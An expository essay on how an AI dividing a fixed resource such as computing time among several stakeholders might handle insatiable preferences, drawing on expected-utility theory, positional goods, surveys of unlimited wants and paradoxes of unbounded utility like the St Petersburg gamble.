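# How an AI should treat preferences that no amount of resources can satisfy

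## Preferences, utility and a stock that is too small

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works for several people at once often has to divide something among them, such as computing time, money or storage. Some people want a limited amount and are content once they have it, while others would always like more. Economists and philosophers have long studied such divisions, mostly with governments, markets and families in mind. Their rules are the obvious ones to build into an AI, but several of them go wrong when one person's wants are unlimited.

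A stakeholder is a person, group or other being whose preferences the AI should take into account. A preference is satiable if some finite amount of a resource satisfies it completely, and the smallest such amount is its satiation point. A preference is insatiable if more of the resource is always better, even if only slightly.

Most of what follows uses one example, in which an AI has 100 units of computing time to divide among three people. Ana needs 10 units and gains nothing from an eleventh. Ben needs 30. Cora always wants more, and each unit is worth as much to her as the one before. A larger stock would not end the competition, because Cora could use every unit that Ana or Ben receives.

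Cora's preferences may come from a moral view rather than from greed. In an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources can achieve about twice the value, without limit. The standard case is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. About 20 billion galaxies lie within reach of a future civilisation, so on a linear view even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that most resources bring diminishing returns at familiar scales, so treating Cora's preferences as exactly linear from the first unit to the hundredth is a simplification.

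### From preferences to numbers

In decision theory, to prefer one option to another is to judge it more desirable or choice-worthy. A utility function assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. If Ana prefers 10 units to 5, and 5 to none, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent her preferences correctly, and so do 900, 1 and 0. Utilities that represent only the order of the options are called ordinal utilities.

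Marginal utility is the utility that one further unit adds. Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic account of why it usually falls in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954. In his example, a very poor man holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. By the rule mathematicians then used, the ticket is worth 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The ticket has a different value for each man because its value depends on the utility of the money rather than the amount.

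Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin, each has an even chance of ending with 50 or 150. Under logarithmic utility, that prospect is worth the same as having the square root of 50 × 150, a little under 87 ducats, for certain, so both players lose the equivalent of about 13 ducats by agreeing to a fair bet.

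Bernoulli's treatment includes the older rule as a special case, in which utility rises in proportion to the gain and the curve is a straight line. Cora fits this case, so an even chance of 100 units or nothing is exactly as good to her as 50 units for certain. The logarithmic curve never goes flat either, so a person it describes is also insatiable, though each further ducat matters less. Ana's curve rises until she has 10 units and is flat after that. Bernoulli also noticed an awkward case, in which a rich prisoner who owns 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom values that gain more than a poorer man would. Ben's computing job could be similar, with no benefit until he receives the thirtieth unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section assumes instead that every unit up to his thirtieth helps him equally, and likewise for Ana up to her tenth.

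When the result of an act is uncertain, decision theorists calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be in the same order, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A choice under risk can therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes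 as well as their order.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, found a way to measure those gaps by asking people about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holiday destinations. Someone who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. We adjust the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

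The AI could learn the shape of its stakeholders' preferences by asking the same questions. Cora is indifferent between a guaranteed 60 units and a 60% chance of all 100. Ana would not give up a guaranteed 10 units for any chance of 100 short of certainty, because 100 units do no more for her than 10.

Their theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure works. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, then some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse holds too. The axioms are these:

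- *Completeness.* The person can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity.* For any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- *Independence.* If two lotteries share the same chance of the same prize, that shared part makes no difference to which of them the person prefers.

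None of these axioms is beyond dispute. Completeness, for instance, requires a person to be able to rank making two more people literate against letting two more people reach the age of sixty, and it is doubtful that anyone must be able to do so. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument, in which someone with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades and end up with the original option and less money. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who would refuse to risk death for $10, though the same people will accept a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

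The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample to independence in the early 1950s. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. In a second choice, the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options pay nothing under either, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now prefer the chance of $2,500. Both options changed in the same way, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function can represent these people as maximising expected utility. An AI that measures its stakeholders' preferences with expected utility therefore idealises them.

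Even when all four axioms hold, the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could just as well have the utilities 1, 4 and 5, since 4 is also three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. The technical term for this is that the utility function is unique up to positive linear transformation.

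This freedom is harmless for one person, but it matters when we add two people's utilities together. Suppose two travellers rank the three cities the same way and both are indifferent at a chance of 3/4. Their utility functions can be identical. Yet Cardiff may be a dream come true for one traveller and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, merely "the best of a bad lot" for the other. Their choices between holidays, or between lotteries over holidays, would not reveal the difference. The encyclopedia compares treating Alice's 10 as equal to Bob's 10, when each person's utilities rest on their own preferences, to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving.

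The classical utilitarians had less trouble here, at least in principle, because they took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness, which one person might have more of than another. Most decision theorists today take it to measure preference. Bernoulli also saw this problem, noting that some people care more about one ducat than others who are less rich care about many, but he set it aside because his theory concerned one individual at a time. An AI with three stakeholders cannot set it aside. Methods for putting different people on one scale exist, but all of them need assumptions that the theorem does not provide.

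### Capture

If the AI follows the utilitarian rule, it picks the division with the highest total utility, so it needs a utility scale for each person. Ana's and Ben's scales can each run from 0, for no computing time, to 1, for all the time they need. Each useful unit is then worth 0.1 to Ana and about 0.033 to Ben. Cora has no satiation point to serve as the top of her scale, so the AI has to settle in some other way what a unit is worth to her. The total is highest when each unit goes to whoever gains most from it, so the division depends on the value the AI sets for Cora.

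| Utility of one unit to Cora | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cora gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, Ben's 30 units would add 1 to the total if he had them but add 1.5 if Cora has them, so he gets nothing. In the third row, Ana loses her ten units as well. Cora's preferences are the same in all three rows. She ranks every amount of computing time, and every gamble over amounts, the same way whether a unit counts as 0.01 or 0.2, because the theorem does not fix the unit of her scale. Whether Ben gets everything he needs or nothing therefore depends on a number that no fact about Cora's choices could confirm.

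A larger stock would not help. If each unit were worth 0.2 to Cora, the AI would give her all of a million units, even though Ana wants only ten. Falling marginal utility would protect Ana only partly. Suppose her first sliver of time is worth 0.2 per unit and this rate falls steadily to zero at her tenth unit, so that her full 10 units are still worth 1. If a unit is worth 0.05 to Cora, the AI stops serving Ana at 7.5 units, because any further time would do more for Cora. If it is worth 0.2, Ana gets none. The AI gives a unit to someone else only when it is worth more to them than to Cora, and its worth to Cora never falls, however much she already has.

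In the rest of this discussion, capture means that one party takes nearly the whole allocation because of the form of its preferences, not because its claim is stronger. If Cora were using the computing time to stop an epidemic while Ana and Ben rendered holiday videos, giving her everything might be right, and it would not be capture. In the example, however, she gets nearly everything only because her want is open-ended and the utility scale favors her.

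Scale alone would not be enough, because if the AI overestimates how much Ana cares by a factor of a thousand, she still takes only 10 units, and the others lose at most that. If it makes the same mistake about Cora, the others lose everything. Insatiable preferences therefore need separate treatment, and an AI that is roughly right about how much people care can still be badly wrong about who should get what.

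### Arbitrary dismissal

A designer who sees the third row of the table may have the AI leave Cora out, because nothing will ever satisfy her and trying seems pointless. The AI then gives Ana 10 units and Ben 30 and leaves 60 unused, even though Cora could have used all of them without leaving anyone else with less.

Dismissing Cora's preference because it can never be fully satisfied is wasteful, and it also rests on bad reasoning. The units she could have are not worthless to her just because she would want more, and her first ten may matter to her as much as Ana's ten matter to Ana. Compare her with someone who needs 1,000 units and values each of them equally. That person's want has a limit, but the AI has only 100 units to divide, so the two would make the same choice in every case it could offer them. A designer who serves that person and ignores Cora is relying on a difference that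 is irrelevant to the decision. Arbitrary dismissal means giving a preference little or no weight for a reason we would not accept for other preferences, and "she would still want more afterwards" is such a reason.

The obvious fix is to serve Ana and Ben first and give Cora the remaining 60, as in the first row of the table. This wastes nothing and stops anyone from taking nearly everything, but it looks fair largely because the stock happens to be 100. With 40 units, the same policy gives Ana and Ben all they need and Cora nothing, which dismisses her preferences again. Anyone defending the policy would have to explain why the insatiable party always comes last. An equal split gives each person 33⅓ units, which is 23⅓ more than Ana can use and 3⅓ more than Ben can use, so nearly 27 units that Cora wants go to waste. Economists have better division rules than these, but each needs its own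 defence.

Researchers disagree about what would count as a defence. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), the philosopher Gabriel objects to two common views, that an AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that both give an AI too little guidance when it deals with multiple parties, and that both neglect the need to justify its operation to the people it affects. He favours principles that come out of a fair process. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a contractualist approach that similarly aims to justify an AI's goals and standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. The paper also gives a practical reason for this approach: people are likely to agree on norms and principles far more easily than on a metric for comparing everyone's preferences.

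That standard is demanding, but it fits the example well. Ben can reasonably object if he gets nothing because somebody entered 0.05 for Cora when 0.03 would have described her equally well, and Cora can reasonably object if 60 units sit idle. A rule for dividing the computing time has to meet both objections, and it should still work if the stock shrinks to 40 units or Ben turns out to need 90. Which rule avoids both capture and arbitrary dismissal, and how could the AI justify it to all three of them?

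## Different ways in which a preference can be insatiable

Cora values her hundredth unit of computing time as much as her first. Most insatiable preferences are less demanding than hers, and some become so weak after a few units that an AI could nearly ignore them. Economists often assume that preferences are monotone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines as always preferring a larger bundle of goods to a smaller bundle of the same goods. This assumption doesn't specify how much better the larger bundle is.

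### Four utility functions

Let x be the number of units a person has.

- *min(x, s)* is the smaller of x and the satiation point s. Utility rises by 1 with each unit up to s and then stops rising. Ana's preference has this shape, with s = 10.
- *1 − e^(−x)*, where e is about 2.718, rises with every unit but never reaches 1. The preference is insatiable, yet the utility has a ceiling.
- *ln x*, the natural logarithm, is the function Bernoulli proposed. It has no ceiling.
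- *x* is linear, like Cora's preference.

| Units (x) | min(x, 10) | 1 − e^(−x) | ln x | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.865 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 2.303 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.99998 | 2.398 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | just under 1 | 4.605 | 100 |

Each function's scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column mean anything. A person can always want more and still have bounded utility. Someone with the function 1 − e^(−x) would want more even with a million units, but ten units already provide 99.995% of the utility that any amount could provide. With ten units, this person would refuse any gamble with more than a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing them all, however large the prize.

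Unbounded utility, in turn, does not mean that the next unit is worth much. The logarithm has no ceiling, but the 101st unit adds only about a seventieth of what the second unit added. (Unbounded functions also lead to paradoxes about tiny chances of enormous prizes, which are a separate problem.)

Capture depends mainly on how fast the value of each further unit falls. Suppose Cora had each of these functions in turn. As before, the AI maximises total utility and counts each of Ben's 30 units as worth 1/30. The table below shows the number of units Cora receives before Ben gets his first, and the number she would receive if the AI overestimated her utility by a factor of a thousand.

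| Cora's utility | Units she gets before Ben gets any | The same, with her utility multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| min(x, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| ln x | 30 | 30,000 |
| x | all of them | all of them |

With the bounded function, Cora is insatiable but delays Ben less than a satiable person who needs ten units would, and the AI's huge mistake delays him by only about seven more units. With the logarithm, a large enough stock always reaches Ben, though the mistake makes the required stock a thousand times larger. The linear function is the only one with which no stock is large enough to reach him. The danger of capture thus comes from marginal utility that falls slowly or not at all. Many insatiable preferences pose little danger, and a satiable person who needs 30,000 units could take the whole stock.

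### Wanting more than other people

In all four functions, Cora's utility depends only on what she has, but other preferences also depend on what everyone else has. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel whatever others have. He thought relative needs, which people feel only if meeting them lifts them above others, might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

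Suppose Ana wants at least one unit more than Ben, and Ben wants at least one unit more than Ana. Neither wants an endless quantity, because a finite amount satisfies each of them once the other's amount is fixed. But no stock of any size can satisfy both. The AI could also please Ana by taking units from Ben and throwing them away, which would do nothing for her under any of the four functions above.

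The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. He coined the term "positional goods" but never defined it clearly, and scholars now use it in several ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets Hirsch as meaning scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased, or can barely be increased, without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term. Examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and top jobs. The economist Robert Frank instead uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind.

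The difference matters here because Hirsch's goods can cause endless competition among people with modest wants. Suppose ten families each want one house by the sea because they like the sea, and none wants a second house or cares what the neighbours own. If the coast has room for only three houses, making all ten families richer only raises the price. Hirsch also described pleasant suburbs that become crowded as more people move in, and applicants for leadership jobs who spend ever longer in education to reach posts that once required less. Tyssedal stresses that this waste can occur even if nobody cares about status. First place in the queue for a computer is positional in Hirsch's sense, but computing time is not, because people can build more computers.

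### Putting one good before all others

Some people give absolute priority to one good. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. A person who ranks biodiversity ahead of money in this way prefers even the smallest gain in biodiversity to any sum of money.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such a preference. If two goods both come in continuously varying amounts, then for every amount of the first, having some of the second must give higher utility than having none, which leaves a gap between the two utilities. The gaps for different amounts of the first good cannot overlap, because more of the first good always gives higher utility, however much there is of the second. Each gap contains at least one fraction, but there are far too few fractions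 for every amount of the first good to have a different one. Such a preference also violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom, so the AI cannot measure it with lotteries in the usual way.

A preference can take absolute priority and still be satiable. If Ben puts his 30 units of computing time ahead of everything else, he is still content once he has 30. Demand becomes endless when more resources can always add a little to the good that comes first. Someone who puts the survival of a rare species first might spend any budget on reducing its risk of extinction, and refuse to exchange the next million for anything else even when it would lower the risk by almost nothing.

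Surveys have found many people who appear to think this way. Spash and Hanley reported in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* that a significant share of people refused to make trade-offs involving biodiversity, and other surveys have put the share as high as a quarter. Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006) were more sceptical, pointing out that strict priority is hard to distinguish in such surveys from a high but limited value. Their own evidence suggested that people who appeared to hold strict priorities held at most a modified form of them. A refusal to name a price is therefore weak evidence that no price exists, and an AI that took every refusal literally would give some stakeholders far more than their preferences warrant.

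### Groups that grow

A group that keeps growing can also want more without limit, even when none of its members does. Suppose each member needs 10 units, as Ana does, and the group starts with one member and doubles every year. A stock of 100 units is enough for ten members, so it is too small after the fourth doubling, when there are 16. A stock of a million units is enough for 100,000 members and is too small after the seventeenth doubling. Making the stock ten thousand times larger therefore delays the shortage by only thirteen years.

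A group's demand for resources can grow without limit even if each member needs only so much, because the group can keep adding members. Keynes's forecast that the economic problem might be solved within a hundred years assumed no important increase in population, and he listed the power to control population first among the four things he expected to determine how quickly people got there. Total utilitarianism is similar, because each happy life may need only so much, but adding another always counts as an improvement. If an AI counts the group as one stakeholder, it faces an insatiable preference, and if it counts each member, it faces a growing number of satiable ones. The choice affects how much everyone else receives, and counting each member gives groups a reason to copy or multiply their members to gain a larger share.

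### How common are unlimited wants?

Economics textbooks often present unlimited wants as a fact about human nature. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the psychologist Paul Bain quotes a textbook by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that attributes scarcity to "unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". He complains that such books offer either no evidence or only anecdotes, such as that someone who buys a car will obviously soon want a better one.

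Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents. As Bain explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (2022), the researchers asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The odds were the same for every prize, so people could choose a larger one without taking more risk or working longer hours.

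The share of people who chose the top prize ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. These sums are not always extravagant. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports the researchers' calculation that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78 only $25,000 a year.

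A country's level of economic development did not predict whether its people had unlimited wants. People with unlimited wants tended to be younger, live in cities and value power, success and independence. They were also more common in countries with a stronger focus on group life and greater acceptance of inequality. In Indonesia, which fits that description, almost 40% of the sample chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% in the United Kingdom. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* reports that China was an exception, with few people having unlimited wants even though the country scores high on both cultural measures.

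The lottery is a reasonable test of whether someone has a satiation point, because people who always want more money have little reason to turn down a larger prize at the same odds. Some may have turned one down because they feared what great wealth would do to their lives, or did not want to seem greedy. The result is less informative about those who chose $100 billion, because someone who would be content with $50 billion would also have chosen the top prize if $10 billion was too little. The lottery also cannot distinguish between the three insatiable functions, since someone with a bounded utility function would choose the top prize even if the last $90 billion added almost no utility.

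The question was also about each person's own ideal life, so it may have missed what people want for causes they support. Some answers may reflect such wants. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did.

Economists who objected to the survey pointed to work by Richard Easterlin on US data collected between 1975 and 1991. Participants said which of ten goods, including nice clothes, travel, a second car and a vacation home, they owned and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people's wants rose as fast as their incomes, leaving them about two goods short on average. He had used selected subsets of the data. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a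 third reported no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer of them on average. Bain adds that only about half wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and that this share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s.

Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot cover everything people might want, since someone who owned all ten might still have wanted a yacht. Bain replies that the same list had been good enough for Easterlin's conclusion. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the data cannot settle whether wants eventually run out.

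Bain also reports that a journal editor, an economics professor, rejected the paper partly on the grounds that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. That objection is reasonable for most economic models. To predict how a household will spend $50,000, an economist only has to assume that the household would want a little more of something, which neither study contradicts. The studies do count against the textbook claim that everyone's wants are unlimited.

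### Where spending goes as people get richer

Even a weak preference can dominate a person's spending if they become rich enough and the returns from satisfying it diminish slowly enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, considers this as a reason to expect more altruism in a very rich future. Satisfying self-interested preferences usually brings rapidly diminishing returns, while the returns from satisfying some altruistic preferences are close to linear.

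Suppose a person's utility is the natural logarithm of the dollars they spend on themselves, plus one millionth for each dollar they give to a cause. The next dollar they spend on themselves adds roughly 1 divided by the amount they already spend. If they have $50,000 a year, spending that dollar on themselves adds twenty times as much utility as giving it away, so they give nothing. Once they spend $1 million on themselves, spending and giving add the same amount, and every further dollar goes to the cause. A person with $10 million a year would give away 90% of it, and a person with $1 billion would give away 99.9%, although they have the same values as the person who gives nothing.

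The same calculation applies if the preference with slowly diminishing returns is selfish. Forethought gives the examples of people who find 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, who collect galaxies for their own sake, or who want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Present-day giving is not very encouraging either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence, and some billionaires may plan to give later. But a billionaire with the utility function above would already be giving away nearly all of their income, so most billionaires must either care much less about good causes than that function implies or still have other uses for their money.

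Slowly diminishing preferences could also spread because their holders accumulate more. People who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save, and compound interest increases their share of the world's wealth. Keynes calculated that the £40,000 Queen Elizabeth had in hand after Drake's voyage of 1580 would have grown to about £4 billion by 1930 at 3¼% a year, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments. However, patient people may be selfish or mistaken about what is good. And if someone makes the major decisions about the future early, patient people's savings will not have had time to grow.

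The survey results still suggest that a much richer world could give many people everything they want for themselves. At $10 million each, eight billion people would need $80 quadrillion, about 5,000 times the total wealth of today's billionaires. But the results cannot show that competition would then end. Even if only 8% of people have unlimited wants, those people will want whatever is left, and their preferences will determine how the world uses it.

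How hard two parties would fight over a resource depends on the shape of their utility functions. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler considers two parties dividing a stock that is about to grow a thousandfold. If each starts with half and has logarithmic utility, a party gains about 6.9 by keeping half of the larger stock and about 7.5 by seizing 90%, a difference hardly worth the risk of a war. With linear utility, 90% is worth 80% more than half however large the stock becomes, so abundance doesn't reduce the incentive to seize more.

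Drexler also warns against applying one fixed curve across such a range. A logarithmic function gives the same value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 as to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people who now live on $100,000 would want the first much more. A curve that fits people's choices at today's incomes may therefore badly mispredict what they would want if they were a thousand times richer. The lottery answers have the same weakness, since they come from people imagining $100 billion while living on ordinary incomes.

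## Bounded and unbounded utility functions

A utility function is bounded if no outcome's utility can rise above some ceiling or fall below some floor. Cora's has no ceiling, because each further unit of computing time adds as much utility as the one before. Several well-known arguments, all developed from one gamble, are meant to show that no rational agent can have a utility function like hers. If they are sound, an AI might be able to discount her preference as incoherent without being arbitrary.

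### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If the first tails comes on toss n, Cora gets 2ⁿ units of computing time, so she has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible ending adds 1 to the expected number of units. There are infinitely many possible endings, so the expected number is infinite, and Cora would give up any fixed amount of computing time to play.

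The problem arises even when the game is finite. If the game stops after 101 tosses, it is worth 101 units to Cora, so she would give up a guaranteed 100 units to play it, even though she would then have a 63 in 64 chance of ending up with 64 units or fewer. She would do so because of a set of very unlikely prizes, the largest of which is about 2.5 million trillion trillion units.

In 1728, the mathematician Gabriel Cramer described a version with prizes half as large. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* (Arrow and Priebsch, 2014) quotes his remark that no reasonable man would pay 20 ducats to play. One of his remedies was to treat any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 16.8 million, as no better than 2²⁴, which makes the game worth 13 ducats.

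The four utility functions from the previous section give very different values for the game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on:

| Utility function | Guaranteed units that are as good as the game |
|---|---|
| min(x, 10) | 4.25 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | about 2.6 |
| ln x | 4 |
| x | more than any finite number |

The logarithm is unbounded, and it gives this game a modest value only because the prizes grow slowly enough. If the prizes were 4, 16, 256, 65,536 units and so on, each the square of the one before, their logarithms would double at every step and the expected utility would again be infinite. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that for every unbounded utility function there is a game with infinite expected utility.

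An infinite expected utility conflicts with the continuity axiom. The axiom implies that some lottery between playing the game and having nothing is exactly as good to Cora as having 100 units. But any chance of playing, even one in a trillion, has infinite expected utility, so she prefers it to the 100 units, and no such lottery exists. According to Arrow and Priebsch, we can avoid the conflict by either limiting the gambles that the theory covers or bounding the utility function. They explore the second option, noting that the first would also rule out power laws, which are popular in models of climate change.

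Cora also values the game above any prize it can give. Suppose she holds a ticket and learns that it has won 8 units. She would give up 100 units to swap it for a new ticket, and she would do the same whatever the ticket had won. She can therefore foresee that hearing the result will leave her with a new ticket and 100 fewer units, which is worse than the ticket she holds now. So she would give up 50 units to avoid hearing the result.

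### Savage's axioms

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. He thought at the time that bounding utility was a reasonable extra assumption, though mathematically awkward. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered that his axioms already implied that utility is bounded, as he noted in a footnote to the second edition.

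Four of his assumptions are enough to see why:

- *Completeness.* A person can compare any two acts, including acts with infinitely many possible consequences.
- *Fine division.* Events can be split into less and less likely ones, as repeated coin tosses do.
- *Improvement.* Replacing a consequence with a better one, in states that have some chance of occurring, makes the act better.
- *Comparison with consequences.* An act that is better than every possible consequence of another act is at least as good as that act.

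Suppose Cora's utility is unbounded, and call the St Petersburg game A. Let B be the same game except that tails on the first toss gives 4 units instead of 2. By improvement, B is better than A. But every possible consequence of B is a finite number of units, and A is better than any finite number of units, so A is at least as good as B. These conclusions contradict each other. The contradiction disappears only if utility has a ceiling, because then no such game exists.

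A defender of unbounded utility can give up completeness. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Wakker (1993) argues that completeness is the main reason Savage's postulates force utility to be bounded, though other writers mostly blamed the assumptions about dividing events and comparing acts with consequences. He knows of no sensible way to rank all the acts with infinite expected utility. He proved a version of Savage's theorem that relaxes only completeness and allows unbounded utility as long as the acts being compared have finite expected utility. Cora could then rank every bet with normally distributed prizes, for instance, but would have no preferences about the full St Petersburg game. This seems a small concession, since completeness was already doubtful for much more ordinary choices.

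### A sure loss, and a gamble better than itself

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that a series of bets that each look favourable can lead an agent with unbounded utility into a certain loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, outlines his construction. The construction also works with a fair coin and Cora's units. Someone again tosses the coin until it lands tails, and each bet is void unless one of the listed results occurs.

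| Bet | Cora wins | Cora loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 units if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1 unit if it comes later |
| 2 | 12 units if it is on toss 2 | 4 units if it is on toss 1 |
| 3 | 34 units if it is on toss 3 | 13 units if it is on toss 2 |
| 4 | 86 units if it is on toss 4 | 35 units if it is on toss 3 |

The list continues in the same way forever. Each bet has an expected gain of 1 unit. For bet 2, that is a quarter of 12 minus half of 4. Yet if Cora takes all the bets, she always loses overall. If the first toss is tails, she wins 3 on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If the first tails comes on the second toss, she loses 1 on bet 1, wins 12 on bet 2 and loses 13 on bet 3, a net loss of 2. She also loses 2 if the first tails comes later, because she loses 1 on bet 1 and the bet after her winning one loses 1 unit more than she won.

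A ceiling on utility would stop this early. Someone who could never gain more than 50 units of utility would turn down bet 4, because a 1/16 chance of gaining 50 does not make up for a 1/8 chance of losing 35.

Cora's defender can reply that accepting each bet does not commit her to accepting infinitely many of them together. Any finite number of the bets is a good deal. For example, the first three together have an expected gain of 3 units, because of a 1/8 chance of finishing 33 units ahead. McGee granted that mortals never face an infinite series of bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having finitely many choices to make. A commenter on the essay compared McGee's argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 and so on. Its terms can be grouped to give either 1 + 1 + 1 and so on or −1 − 1 − 1 and so on. People conclude from this that some sums have no answer,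 not that there is a largest integer.

Another commenter proposed allowing unbounded utility only where enormous outcomes are sufficiently improbable. Suppose an agent values each planet at 1 and thinks the chance of there being exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Its utility has no upper limit, but the expected number of planets is only 2, and the agent would not believe a casino that promised it millions of planets. However, the agent must be confident in advance that large prizes become unlikely fast enough, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that confidence.

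Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published impossibility results in 2022 that need neither an endless series of choices nor a utility function. The simplest one has three premises. There is an endless list of prizes, each so much better than the last that an even chance of it, with nothing otherwise, is preferable to having the last one for certain. No lottery is better than itself. And if we replace every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts. For Cora, the prizes can be 1, 3, 9 and 27 units and so on, and the proof runs as follows:

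1. Take a lottery with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 1 unit, a 1/8 chance of 3 units, a 1/16 chance of 9 units and so on.
2. Replace each result with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. Nothing becomes an even chance of 1 unit, 1 unit becomes an even chance of 3, and 3 units become an even chance of 9. Cora prefers each replacement, so she must prefer the new lottery.
3. Work out the new chances. Half of the original 1/2 chance of nothing has become a 1/4 chance of 1 unit. Half of the 1/4 chance of 1 unit has become a 1/8 chance of 3 units, and so on up the list. The remaining chance, 1/2, is the chance of nothing.
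4. These are the chances Cora started with, so the lottery is better than itself.

Christiano also showed that the problem gets worse if losses can be as extreme as gains. Suppose the prizes are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The first four contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125 and about −1.69 to the expected total. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad on balance. If we instead set the first aside and pair the rest, every part is good. The same lottery is therefore both worse and better than nothing, assuming only that a mixture of bad lotteries is bad and a mixture of good ones is good.

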